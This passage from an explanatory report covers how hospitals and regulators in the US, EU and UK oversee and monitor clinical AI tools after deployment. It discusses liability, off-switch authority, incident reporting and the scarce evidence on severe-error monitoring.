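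Contracts can shift responsibility away from the developer. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor with a similar licence may have less financial reason to look for severe errors, so hospitals should not assume that it is looking for them.

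Someone must also have the authority to switch the tool off. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, advises hospitals to decide who that is before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides the authority into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. In the chart-summary example, any doctor could ignore a summary, the senior clinician on duty could suspend the tool for long charts, and the hospital's AI oversight committee could decide when to restore it. If only the committee could suspend the tool, a fault found on a Friday night might continue until Monday. Drills can show whether staff know whom to call and whether the off switch works.

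### Rules in the United States

US device law relies mainly on reports of individual events. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA can also order further surveillance of some higher-risk devices. None of these general rules requires a manufacturer or hospital to measure a severe-error rate.

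The FDA encourages monitoring of real-world performance and has asked how organisations evaluate AI devices after deployment. According to Bettelheim, in November 2026 the agency was still considering whether these devices need a new regulatory framework.

The FDA's public database of these reports has weaknesses besides unreported errors. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found missing, vague and inaccurate entries. The database also doesn't record how well a model's training data represent the patients it is used on, although a poor match is one of the main risks specific to AI.

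*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both figures were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. This could mean that AI devices are safer or that their errors are harder to recognise. For example, a surgeon who would notice a broken instrument may never learn that software overlooked a tumour.

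Many clinical AI tools are not medical devices under US law. The law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and a tool that only drafts notes may also not count as a device. If the chart summariser in the example was not a device, the device-reporting rules would not apply, even if a summary that left out an anticoagulant led to a death.

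Other federal agencies cover parts of the gap. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one office certifies health-record technology and sets transparency rules for its predictive tools, while the agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through payment and conditions of participation. No single agency oversees a tool from approval through use on patients, and state laws vary.

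### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Of these rules, this trend reporting comes closest to tracking a severe-error rate because a manufacturer has to know how often incidents normally happen, but it counts only incidents that someone has noticed.

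The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. Khan and Saeed explain that many AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The article doesn't specify a severe-error rate, although a vendor could include one in its plan. Other articles require logs and a way for people to override or suspend the system, and a hospital would need both after an alarm.

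The Act originally applied its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in 2026. Khan and Saeed note that the new law also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A hospital that wants monitoring data sooner should ask for them in its contract.

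A tool's regulatory status in the EU depends more on how people use it than on the model inside it. In Khan and Saeed's example, a model is subject only to transparency duties when staff use it for administration, but it becomes regulated device software when it gives advice about a particular patient. A hospital could change a tool's status without changing the software, for instance if doctors began asking a note-writing tool which drug to prescribe.

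In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to follow a surveillance plan, report serious incidents and look for trends. Like the EU's rules, they don't require a severe-error rate. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. He expects patients to benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

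### How much monitoring happens now

Few good figures show how many hospitals monitor their AI tools, and even fewer cover severe errors. Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for FDA-registered tools with a surveillance plan, but that figure covers only what manufacturers planned. Some manufacturers may not carry out their plans, and some hospitals may monitor tools that have no plan.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was entirely absent goes too far, because researchers may not have described everything a hospital did, and 12 studies can't represent hospitals in general. Still, researchers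 would have had good reason to mention continuing oversight if their project had set it up.

El Arab and colleagues also found little direct evidence from tools in live use. Most of it came from radiology and wealthy countries, so we can learn little from it about how hospitals monitor language models or how clinics with fewer staff could do so.

The FDA is now funding some of the missing work. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real-world use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it and wants to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals, so it is too early to know whether the project will measure severe errors or only general performance. Because the project concerns devices, it may not cover note-writing tools and other software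 that device law excludes.
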